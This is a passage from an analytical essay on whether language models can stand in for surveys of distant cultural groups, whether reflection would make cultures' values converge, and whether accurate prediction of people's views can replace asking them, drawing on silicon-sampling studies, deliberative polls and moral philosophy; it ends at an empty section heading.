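A model's accuracy for a doubly absent group is also hard to measure. Every country in the comparison had more than a thousand survey respondents, and the survey's organisers translate the questionnaire only into languages spoken as a first language by at least 15 per cent of a country's people. A model is probably less accurate for a remote community that speaks a minority language than it is for these countries.

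### Predicting a whole group from the others

The company can test a model by hiding one country's answers and having the model predict them, as with Pakistan in the Moral Machine data. It should also predict them with a simple method, such as copying the answers of the most similar country it has surveyed. If the model isn't more accurate than the simple method, there is little reason to use it. Even this test may overstate the model's accuracy, because the World Values Survey's results are public and the model may have been trained on them.

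*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* tests two small open models on 30 countries in the European Social Survey. The models answer 42 questions as 685 people from each country, with each person described by 20 traits. The paper compares the models' predictions for each country with the average of the other countries in its region.

The neighbours' average was closer to the truth on 41 of the 42 questions. Its typical error was 5.6 per cent of the length of the answer scale, compared with 18 per cent for the better of the two models. On the company's scale from 1 to 5, these errors would be about 0.2 and 0.7 points. The neighbours' average was also slightly better at ranking the countries.

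Almost all of the model's ability to tell countries apart came from the countries' names. Given only people's sex and age, the model produced country averages that had a correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, and adding details about people's education, income, politics or households brought no consistent improvement. Giving the model the wrong nationality for people made its predictions worse than giving it none. The model seems to use one estimate for each country and apply it to everyone there. That estimate could come from real surveys or from national stereotypes, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

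Larger models would probably do better, and Europe favours the neighbours' average because nearly every country there has neighbours with good surveys. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, tried a harder case. They trained seven models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries, none of them in Africa, and then tested them on eight African countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria. To measure how much the models relied on knowing the particular country, the researchers repeated the test with a random country's name in the question. These are the errors for one model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

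| | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.139 | 0.126 |
| After training, with a random country's name | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| After training, with the right country's name | 0.060 | 0.080 |

The model's error fell by more than half on questions it had seen in training. But nearly four fifths of that improvement remained when the question named a random country, so the model had mostly learned how people in general answer these questions. On new questions, naming the right country instead of a random one made almost no difference. The company has a new question and a district it has never surveyed, so the last column is closest to its situation.

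Cao and colleagues report that their trained models generally beat a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the most similar cases in the training data. This supports training a model when there are no good surveys nearby. They still advise against replacing surveys with such simulations for now, because even the best models made systematic errors. All the models also made countries look more alike than they are.

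Models might also learn about values from what people do. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the software company Adobe, trained models on 1.5 million adverts shown to Americans on Facebook and Meta's other services. Among other tasks, the models learned to predict which age group, sex or state had engaged most with an advert. The researchers then tested the models on surveys not used in training, including a collection of questions asked around the world.

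The gains were small. On a 100-point score for similarity to global opinion, the smallest model rose from 83.6 to 86.7. The next size up scored 87.3 with training on adverts (85.6 in the article's text) and 87.0 without it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that American audiences are varied enough to teach a model about other cultures. If so, this would support predicting the values of distant groups from those of Americans, but differences this small could easily have other causes.

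### What some real answers add

Researchers can do more when they have some answers from the group itself. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, had a language model create up to 300 imaginary people with varied outlooks and answer a survey as each of them. They then gave each imaginary person a weight, so that

predicted share choosing an answer = total weight of the imaginary people who choose it

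They set the weights to match a real population's answers to most of the questions, then used those weights to predict its answers to the rest. On the World Values Survey, the mean squared error was about 0.015 for the United States and Britain and 0.024 for Hong Kong. The square roots of these figures give the typical error in the predicted percentages, which was about 12 points for the United States and Britain and 15 for Hong Kong.

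This method predicts how people who have already answered some questions would answer a new one. Much of its accuracy comes from fitting the weights to their real answers. In one American survey, giving everyone equal weight instead raised the typical error from 9 points to 18. The company has no answers from the district, so it can't fit the weights this way.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict Hong Kong's answers with a set of imaginary people designed for the United States, after adjusting their weights to fit Hong Kong. Overall, the US set did better than the set designed for Hong Kong, apparently because its answers were more varied. But the Hong Kong set won more often on questions where the two populations differed most, and both sets made their larger errors there. A good average score can therefore hide failures on the questions where the company most needs a prediction.

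*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* uses descriptions of real people's values instead of invented people. The researchers turned World Values Survey respondents' answers to a set of core questions, on matters such as religion and respect for authority, into short written descriptions. A model then answered other questions as if it were each person described. The researchers tested this on the United Kingdom and nine countries with unusual combinations of values. The error fell most for countries that models tend to predict badly, such as Ghana. Adding a person's nationality to the description of their values made only a modest difference.

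This suggests the company could learn more by asking some people in the district general questions about their values than by giving a model the country's name. Those people would join the sample, but they wouldn't have to answer every question the company might want to ask later.

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, starts with a country's known overall survey result and predicts how a group within it will differ. He trained an open model on more than 12 million published sets of percentages for groups defined by traits such as age, sex and region, in about 40 countries, mostly European. On recent opinion surveys, the model correctly predicted the direction of a group's difference 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model that assumed each group would differ in its usual way.

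The differences in overall accuracy were smaller. On 278 questions that Imam had kept out of the training, about 4.5 per cent of answers would have had to move to make the model's predictions correct, compared with 5.1 per cent for the statistical model and 5.6 per cent for repeating the national result. In a separate comparison on new questions, the general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had errors of 3.7 and 3.3 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for Imam's model.

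Imam founded the company that is developing the model commercially. He hasn't released the model or named the sources of its training data, so nobody else can reproduce the results exactly. To use this approach for the farming district, the company would need a reliable national figure for the district's country. It would also have to assume that the differences the model learned between European farmers and the rest of their country apply there.

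In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict the values of subgroups they weren't trained on, using World Values Survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore. They trained small models to give the most common answer in groups such as Malays or people aged 55 to 64, then tested them on combinations such as Malays aged 55 to 64. Training raised the small models' average accuracy from 45 to 62 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-4.1 without this training.

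The models had seen both halves of every new combination, so this test is much easier than predicting the values of the district, whose people aren't a new mixture of familiar American traits. Some groups also gained more than others: accuracy rose from 40 to 55 per cent for Malays aged 55 to 64, and from about 49 to 68 per cent for Chinese Singaporeans aged 25 to 34. When Tan and colleagues measured how far off the answers were, the relative gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups grew. Better average accuracy could therefore leave a little-sampled group further behind.

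### Averages, spread and individuals

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used the same Singapore survey to compare how accurately a model predicted average answers, the spread of answers and individuals' answers. They gave GPT-5.4 details of each of the 2,012 respondents, such as age, education, religion and job, and had it answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times as each person.

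The model's averages were off by just under 0.4 standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. The average answer of *n* randomly chosen people typically differs from the group's true average by about 0.8/√*n* standard deviations, or 0.36 for five people, so surveying about five random Singaporeans would have given equally good averages.

On some questions about family and sexuality, the model erred toward Western opinion. Singaporeans gave divorce an average rating of 4.1 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), but the simulated people rated it above 6. The simulated people were also more accepting of homosexuality than the real respondents. Cultures differ especially widely on such questions, so the model might make a similar mistake about the daughter and the job.

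The simulated people also agreed with each other too much. Nearly all of them said that immigrants fill important jobs, although many real respondents disagreed or found it hard to say. None would excuse benefit fraud, which the real respondents rated 2.5 on average. In the European Social Survey study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was about 60 per cent of the real one, so roughly two thirds of the variance was missing. In the district, the model might leave out the minority who feel strongly that the daughter should go.

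The study of value personas includes a way to restore some of the spread without changing the average. If the model gives probability *p*ₖ to an answer at position *r*ₖ on the scale, the new probability is proportional to

*p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(β*r*ₖ)

A value of *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities, which usually pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers then choose β to move the average back. Suppose the model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 5, 80, 10, 4 and 1 per cent. The average is 2.16, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Setting *T* = 2 raises the average to 2.46. The right β returns the average to 2.16, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

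The researchers chose *T* for each question using the real spread of answers to the other questions, and the results matched human diversity much more closely. For the district, the company would have to get *T* from somewhere else.

Predictions about individuals were much worse than predictions about averages. The simulated Singaporeans gave the same answer as the person they represented only about 40 per cent of the time. In the European study, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was about 0.03. An ordinary regression reached 0.21 using five demographic traits, far fewer facts about each person than the models had.

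Giving a language model some of a person's other opinions improves its predictions only a little. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025), nine open models predicted whether users of a debating website would agree with various statements. On a measure of accuracy where guessing scores about 50, the models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographic details, and 57.8 when also given the user's earlier opinions. The best model reached 63.5. Religious beliefs were the easiest to predict.

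Predictions about individuals can be good when they draw on much richer information about each person. Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 people, using either two-hour interviews with them or their survey answers. The simulations matched people's answers 82 to 86 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. But to reach that accuracy for the daughter in the district, the company would first have to question her at length.

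### Whether surveys measure values in a model

When a person tells an interviewer that divorce is never justifiable, the answer usually reflects a view that the person will still hold next week. A model's answer may depend on how the researcher phrased the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this with 12 models and ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of cultural values. For each model and question, they calculated

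noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

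In 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), the ratio was above 1. Making the instructions friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Two models refused to answer so many questions that the researchers couldn't place them. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, never answered the questions about homosexuality and abortion. The other ten all fell on the self-expression side of the map, where Western countries tend to be, so the models' general Western leaning was much more stable than their exact positions.

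The 42 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined size if they are independent. The ratio can also be high simply because the models give similar answers. A researcher could reduce the noise by averaging over many wordings. Even so, these results are a good reason not to describe a model as having a particular country's values on the basis of one survey.

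The company only needs the model to predict the district's values, which it could do accurately even if it has no stable opinions of its own. But the wording of a prompt affects predictions too. In the European study, the better model ranked countries roughly backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, including whether same-sex couples should be able to adopt. On ten of the 11, a low number meant agreement, and the prompt left this out. In a follow-up experiment, describing the two ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem. If the company asked about the daughter on a scale from 1 to 5 without explaining which end meant that she should decide for herself, the model could get the district's view backwards.

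## Whether reflection would bring distant cultures together

A language model's errors about the farming district are errors about what people there want now. These errors might not matter if reflection would lead everyone to the same values. The company could then work out what its thousand Americans would want with more knowledge and thought, and apply the result in the district, however much the two groups' values differ today.

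### Why disagreements might disappear

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's idealised wishes to agree more than their present ones. Some disagreements rest on different guesses about simple facts, some on poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. For example, he imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

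Better information could also narrow the family dispute. Suppose the average answer is 4 among the Americans and 2 in the district. If hearing that an aunt next door could help with the grandmother raised the district's average to 3 and left the Americans' at 4, half the gap would have been about facts.

Agreement could also come from hatreds cancelling out while affections add up, as Yudkowsky expects. Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Suppose 49 people in group A and 49 in group B each give +1 to their own group's prosperity and −1 to the other's, and two people give +1 to both. Each group's prosperity then scores 49 − 49 + 2 = 2, and the positive total comes entirely from the two people who favor both groups.

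This argument depends on the hostile groups being about the same size. With 59 people in A and 39 in B, B's prosperity scores 39 − 59 + 2 = −18, though CEV's lower bar for preventing things might still protect B. If the base includes only A, nobody cancels A's hatred. The argument therefore supports a broad base much better than a narrow one. It also has little bearing on the family dispute, where hardly anyone wishes anyone harm and people disagree about which of two good things matters more.

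Yudkowsky treats convergence as uncertain. He thinks different reasonable definitions of "volition" might lead to different stable results, and he would let the AI try extrapolating further if people's wishes didn't agree at first. His imaginary al-Qaeda programmers also want the AI to extrapolate a long way, because they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam eventually. The example shows that people with opposite values can all be confident that reflection will lead everyone to their own.

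### Disagreements that seem to survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a disagreement that better information wouldn't remove. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), based on fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, he described children who caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. Hopi adults didn't object, though many other Americans would have. Brandt checked whether a belief explained the difference, such as that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for their suffering, but found none. If anything, the Hopi thought animals were closer to humans than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups simply had different attitudes to the same treatment of animals.

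John Doris and Alexandra Plakias developed this kind of argument in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), using research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honour" in the American South. In one experiment, an accomplice bumped into male students and insulted them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners but only 33 per cent in insulted northerners. In another, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted to a past crime. Southern and western employers were more sympathetic than northern ones if he had killed a man who taunted him about sleeping with his fiancée, but not if he had stolen a car. Doris and Plakias were not convinced that factual error, self-interest or irrationality could explain such differences.

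They also discuss a study in which American and Chinese students read about officials who prevent a deadly riot by jailing an innocent man. The Americans were more likely to call this wrong. The Chinese students were more likely to hold the potential rioters responsible for the man's fate, so the groups may have disagreed partly about who was to blame.

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that such cases rarely establish a fundamental moral disagreement. A researcher must show that both groups understand the situation in the same way, which takes far more knowledge of their other beliefs than an outsider usually has. Southerners might think, for example, that a man who ignores an insult invites worse attacks. Moody-Adams also objects to treating a culture as if it had a single moral view, since its members argue among themselves.

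If she is right about the family dispute, people in both places may agree that nobody should abandon a relative who depends on them, but disagree about whether leaving would count as abandonment. This makes convergence more plausible, but it gives the company no reason to copy the American answer. The same principle could support an answer of 4 where the grandmother has a pension and 2 where she depends on the harvest. To apply the principle correctly, the company would still have to learn how families in the district live.

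Another reply is that nobody has reflected enough to test the claim. Brandt asked what the Hopi believed about birds, but not what they would think after thinking about the question for years. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it as they do about mathematics.

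This is a fair reason not to treat present disagreement as permanent. But if any disagreement can be blamed on too little reflection, no evidence could ever count against convergence. A more useful test is whether some reflection brings cultures somewhat closer. A simple model makes this precise:

remaining gap = (1 − *r*) × original gap

where *r* is the share of the gap that reflection removes. For the company to rely on Americans alone, *r* must be close to 1. If it is 0.7, the two-point gap over the daughter shrinks to 0.6 points, which would be a large improvement but could still leave the groups giving different advice. A negative *r* means that reflection drives the groups apart.

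### Where reflection starts

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that even unlimited reflection would lead everyone to the same values. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and related papers, she argues that people can test a value only against other things they value, and that valuing things doesn't by itself commit anyone to particular values. The values people reach through reflection therefore depend on the values they start with. Her example is an "ideally coherent" Caligula who wants above all to torture people, knows all the relevant facts, and reasons perfectly. On her view, he hasn't made a mistake, although everyone else has good reason to stop him.

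Street's argument doesn't establish how far apart real cultures would end up. Their members start with many of the same feelings because they share an evolved psychology, and her view allows people with similar starting points to reach similar conclusions. But the woman in the district and an American student may start with different ideas about how much a daughter owes her family, and Street's account doesn't guarantee that reflection would remove the difference. Yudkowsky's extrapolations also start from each person's own judgment.

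In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether humanity will converge on values good enough to produce a nearly ideal future. They had argued in their previous essay that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible. They point out that a narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. Similarly, people could reach the best futures if they understood what was good and wanted it enough. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill says that this won't happen by default and would take a serious effort to work out what is morally best.

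Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people's values will fully converge, whether or not there are moral truths independent of what people want. If such truths exist, they may be too alien to motivate anyone, and if they don't, people who start from different values are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific ones. They think it more plausible that people will partly converge and then trade and compromise over their remaining differences, though threats and extortion could destroy the gains.

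Their standard is much higher than the company's. People might never agree on the best possible future but still agree, after reflection, on how to advise the daughter. The idea of compromise matters more for the choice of base. If everyone would reach the same values, the Americans' conclusions could stand in for the district's. But a compromise must account for what each side wants, so the company can't work one out from the Americans' values alone.

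### A test among Americans

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) looked for agreement among people who disagree politically. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three hypothetical questions to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

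A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about how an AI system should respond. If someone offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made or people they admired, and what mattered in those choices. It summarised the answers on a "values card" that the participant could edit. Someone who wanted the girl to follow her religious leader, for example, might care most that she has wise people to talk to.

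GPT-4 next wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, a parent who used to focus on discipline comes to think that encouraging the child's curiosity covers everything that mattered about discipline. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. Where they broadly agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, creating a network they call a "moral graph". To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. If many people think value A is wiser than value B, and others think value C is wiser than A, the first group's votes also count towards C.

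The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgments. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, the researchers had enough votes to consider 71 possible arrows and dropped only two because participants disagreed about the direction. Republicans and Democrats often started from different values and agreed that a third was wiser than either. Afterwards, 89 per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position.

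This is encouraging evidence that people can agree on more than their slogans suggest, but the participants agreed mainly on what an adviser should take into account. The Meaning Alignment Institute says people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, and that it found more agreement by asking a more abstract question. An American and a woman in the farming district could both think it wise to help the daughter understand her family's needs as well as her own, but still disagree about whether she should go.

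GPT-4 may also have produced some of the agreement. It selected pairs of values in which one might plausibly be a wiser version of the other, and Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One way to find out would be to show some participants a story with the change reversed. The sway of the stories matters especially for distant cultures, because language models tend to lean towards Western values. A model might write a more persuasive story about a parent who learns to value independence than about a daughter who learns to value obedience.

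Klingefjord and colleagues write that it remains to be seen how well their process would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In its first report, the institute planned a worldwide version with 100 questions, but the published results are all from the United States.

### Agreement within a culture and between cultures

Republicans and Democrats disagree about abortion, but most of them grew up with the same national media, similar schools and the same legal system. Reflection might bring them together because all humans would reach the same values, or because Americans share assumptions that people elsewhere don't. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because every participant was American.

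Consider three hypotheses, each with a probability of one third before the experiment. Reflection might bring all of humanity to the same values, bring each culture to its own, or fail to produce agreement anywhere. Suppose that a study of Americans would find convergence with probability 0.9 under either of the first two hypotheses and 0.2 under the third. If it does find convergence, the probability of the first hypothesis becomes

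0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 0.45

The probability that each culture converges on its own values is also 0.45. The study has made universal agreement more likely than it was, but no more likely than separate agreements. Ten more American studies with the same result could bring both probabilities close to 0.5, but could not make one more likely than the other.

People within each culture could come to agree more even as the cultures move further apart. Suppose Americans' answers about the daughter range from 2 to 5 at first, with an average of 4, and settle close to 4 after discussion. Suppose the district's answers range from 1 to 4, with an average of 2, and settle close to 1.5. Each community would be more united, but the gap between their averages would have grown from 2 to about 2.5.

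### Deliberation in nine countries

A better test would have people in several countries reflect on the same questions. Meta's Community Forums, run with Stanford University, come fairly close. They used Deliberative Polling, in which members of the public take a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups, question experts, and then take the same survey again.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers an October 2023 forum on AI chatbots, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated over a weekend. Another 1,108 people in control groups answered the surveys without deliberating. A second report with the same title (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025) covers an October 2024 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. That forum had nearly 900 participants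 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

Neither forum was designed to measure convergence between countries, but the published averages can be compared. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest country. The figures for proposals are in points on the survey's rating scale, where most averages fell between 3 and 8. The last two rows use the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

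| | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, average over 35 proposals | 1.15 points | 0.99 points |
| 2023, the same proposals, control groups | 0.89 points | 0.94 points |
| 2023, AI has a positive impact | 27.8 percentage points | 27.3 percentage points |
| 2024, AI has a positive impact | 14.5 percentage points | 24.9 percentage points |

On the 35 proposals, deliberation reduced the average gap by about 14 per cent, so *r* was about 0.14. At that rate, the two-point gap over the daughter would shrink to about 1.7. The gap narrowed on 23 proposals and widened on 12. The control groups moved slightly apart over the same period, which suggests that deliberation had some effect. But the control groups had started closer together, and even after deliberation the gap between countries was a little larger among the participants than among the controls. The people who turned up to deliberate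 evidently differed somewhat from those in the control groups, which makes a small change hard to interpret.

The effect of a weekend of discussion on the gap between countries varied widely by proposal. The gap fell from 1.52 points to 0.60 on whether chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with local ones, mostly because Brazilians became less enthusiastic. On whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their replies, the German average went from 4.04 to 3.92 and the Brazilian average from 7.01 to 6.73, so the gap narrowed only slightly. Countries moved further apart on whether a chatbot should use conversational tactics to draw out a user's deepest feelings, provided that the user knows about it.

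Answers to the question about AI's impact also show that groups can move in the same direction without converging. In 2024, the share with a positive view rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in four of the countries but by only 1 point in South Africa, which had started lowest. Opinions after deliberation aren't necessarily settled either. In the United States, 54.4 per cent of participants had a positive view after the 2023 forum, but only 47.2 per cent of a new sample did after a 2025 forum on AI-equipped glasses.

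The countries agreed on a good deal, but much of that agreement existed before anyone deliberated. Before deliberation in 2023, 67 to 78 per cent of people in each country supported letting chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete their history, and afterwards 78 to 88 per cent did. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes similar preferences for openness and consent in the 2024 forum. A modeller could have predicted the majority view in any of the four 2023 countries from the other three without assuming anything about reflection.

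The 2023 forum provides clearer evidence of convergence within countries. Chang and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved towards each other. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of agreement, because users and non-users from the same country had deliberated together, while Brazilians and Germans had not. Each country held its own discussions in its own language or languages, so the forums didn't test what might happen if people from distant cultures reasoned together, which is part of Yudkowsky's idea that people would have "grown up farther together".

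The forums are also an easy test in some respects. YouGov, a polling company, recruited the 2023 participants from its online panels, and only 9.4 per cent of the people it first interviewed took part. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more alike across countries than their neighbours are. Few people have firm views about chatbots, and all the participants had similar briefing materials, so their opinions could converge more easily than opinions about family duty would. But a weekend is very little reflection compared with the decades Yudkowsky imagines, so the small effect doesn't rule out a larger one after longer reflection.

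To learn more about the family dispute, the company could recruit people from the district and the United States and randomly assign them to separate or mixed discussions. If it provided good interpreters and gave everyone the same facts about the grandmother, it could see whether the two groups' views grew closer and which group changed its views. If only the people from the district changed their minds, the company would need to find out whether they had heard a better argument or had deferred to richer and more educated strangers.

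Another Stanford forum asked people in the United States and India how AI agents should deal with cultural differences. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 people who deliberated in November 2025 preferred agents that ask users about their norms to agents that make assumptions. To follow this preference, the company's system would ask the daughter what her family expects of her, and what she thinks of it, before giving any advice.

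## Whether an accurate prediction can replace being asked

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise" (1955), Americans no longer go to the polls. A computer called Multivac picks one citizen as Voter of the Year, asks him some questions, and uses his answers and its other data to work out how the whole country would have voted. In 2008 it picks Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana. Muller isn't sure he wants the job, because people may blame him if the result is bad. Nobody, including Muller, casts a vote, but afterwards he is proud that his fellow citizens have exercised their right to vote through him.

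Real predictors make mistakes, and those about the farming district could be large. But suppose the company's predictor were never wrong about how people there would answer. Would those people lose anything if the company stopped asking them?

### If only the decision matters

Whether an accurate prediction can replace being asked depends on why people should have a say. Taking part in a decision has instrumental value if it leads to something else worth having, such as a better decision, and intrinsic value if it is worth doing for its own sake. If participation matters only because it improves decisions, a perfect predictor makes it unnecessary, because the system would give the daughter the same advice as if everyone in the district had voted on it.

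Prediction would also save a lot of time. Answering 10,000 one-minute questions about how the company's system should behave would take each resident about four working weeks. A predictor could also count people whom a vote leaves out, such as those with advanced dementia or those who can't leave the harvest to vote. In that respect it might treat people more equally than an election does.

Some researchers have started to build such stand-ins, modeling each voter separately as the designers of virtual democracy do. One team trained language models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could represent those people in collective decisions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) doubt that current models are accurate enough, but also ask whether the idea would be democratic if they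 were. They grant that a model might represent someone more faithfully than a politician does, and think the experiment is worth running.

Their overall verdict is still unfavourable, because they think democracy does more than produce decisions. It affirms that people are equals, gives them control over those who act on their behalf, and lets them exercise civic virtue. It also has practical benefits, since it helps losers accept defeat, brings opponents' views closer together, and pools what people know. Even someone who cares only about results would want these practical benefits, and correctly predicting everyone's vote doesn't automatically provide them.

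A resident who loses a vote by 40 to 60 has some reason to accept the result if she watched the count. If the same figures come from a language model's prediction, she has to trust a calculation that nobody can inspect and that a rival might have tampered with. The company could earn her trust by occasionally holding real votes and comparing them with the predictions, but then it would be asking people again.

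### Agreement that nobody gave

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that hypothetical consent isn't consent, even of a weaker kind. He was criticising John Rawls, who defended principles of justice on the grounds that rational people would choose them if they didn't know their own place in society. In Dworkin's example, a player might have accepted any number of rules for a game if somebody had proposed them beforehand, but it doesn't follow that the others may enforce those rules on a player who never agreed to them. There may be good reasons for a rule, and they may explain why the player would have accepted it, but then those reasons have to justify the rule, and the imagined agreement adds nothing to them.

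Real agreement matters even when it is poor evidence of a person's interests. If someone signs a contract after miscalculating what it is worth to her, her signature is still a strong reason to hold her to it.

Suppose the predictor correctly predicts that 70 per cent of the district would approve of the company's system advising their daughters. The company then knows that its system would be popular, but it doesn't have the residents' permission. A man who takes his neighbour's car because he knows she would have lent it to him also lacks permission. She may forgive him, especially in an emergency, but he could have asked her.

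Philosophers disagree about how much Dworkin's argument proves. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) defends social-contract theories that rely on hypothetical consent. Even on Dworkin's view, what people would accept can be evidence that a rule treats them fairly. The predictor could therefore help the company choose a good rule for the district, but it would not give the company any authority to impose that rule.

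A real say also gives people power over whoever makes the decision. Lazar and Manuali describe democratic control as a "counter-power" to those who act on our behalf. As long as the company follows the predictor, the residents may not notice that they lack this power. But suppose that after five years their wishes become expensive to meet. The company could know from the predictor exactly how angry the residents were and still ignore them. If it needed their votes or signatures, the residents could refuse to give them.

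Prediction probably doesn't give people the say that the all-affected principle demands. When the company predicts a resident's answer, she affects the decision but has no control over it. If she changes her mind, the prediction will change too, but she can't make the company stop using predictions in place of her answer.

### Views that people form by taking part

Many people in the district have probably never considered what a machine should say to somebody's daughter, and might form an opinion only by arguing about it with their neighbours. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute criticises the idea that citizens already have finished preferences for an AI to collect. It argues that people form political views in families, movements and other groups whose members have to keep dealing with one another, and seldom by looking inward.

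The essay's example comes from *Voices in the Code*, David Robinson's book about the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to make room for patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. Reaching a rough consensus took a decade, and not everyone was happy with it. The debate changed what people considered acceptable. A perfect survey of their opinions in the first year would probably have missed the eventual compromise, because they hadn't yet worked it out. The project that learned "societal weights" for kidney patients from 289 online workers involved no such debate.

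Lazar and Manuali have a similar objection to language models that stand in for voters. Such models extrapolate from what people said in an initial survey and give them no chance to change their minds by meeting people who disagree. Debate can also produce new options. Families in the district might propose sharing the grandmother's care between several households, an option that isn't on the company's scale from 1 to 5.

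A better predictor could also simulate the debate and report how it would end, as Leike's simulated panels are meant to do. That could recover the new proposal, but the residents still wouldn't have had the discussion. The company would be advising daughters based on conclusions their parents hadn't reached, for reasons their parents hadn't heard. So besides making its prediction accurate, the company has to choose whether to predict what people think now or what they would think after taking part.

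The claim that political participation is good in itself needs more caution. Lazar and Manuali trace it to Aristotle and to later liberal and republican thinkers, and people in the district may not share this ideal. Some might gladly leave such questions to a machine, but they should be asked about that too.

### Predictions that change opinions

A prediction can influence the opinion it describes. Suppose 30 per cent of the district would always let a daughter decide for herself, 40 per cent never would, and the other 30 per cent follow whatever they believe most of their neighbours think. If the company announces that 30 per cent support the daughters, the followers side with the parents and support is 30 per cent. If it announces 60 per cent, the followers side with the daughters and support rises to 60 per cent. Both announcements would be accurate, so the company can't use accuracy to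 choose between them. Publishing a survey could also sway the followers, but an honest pollster couldn't choose the result.

The advice could also change people's views without any announcement. Suppose everyone moves a share *k* of the way towards the system's advice each year. If the advice stays the same, then after *t* years

remaining gap = (1 − *k*)ᵗ × original gap

If the company gives the district the American answer of 4 when its average is 2, and *k* is a tenth, the two-point gap shrinks to about 0.7 points in ten years. A survey taken then would show that the prediction was nearly right, although it was badly wrong when the company made it.

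With an accurate prediction, the advice would be 2 and the district's average would stay at 2, but people whose answers were above or below 2 would still move towards it. If the standard deviation of their answers started at 1.4 points, it would fall to about 0.5 in ten years, and few people would still hold strong views at either end. A system that adapted its advice to each family could avoid this. The figures are invented, and real people might ignore the advice or react against it, but the example shows that a system can predict the average correctly and still change what people think.

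### The power of whoever owns the predictor

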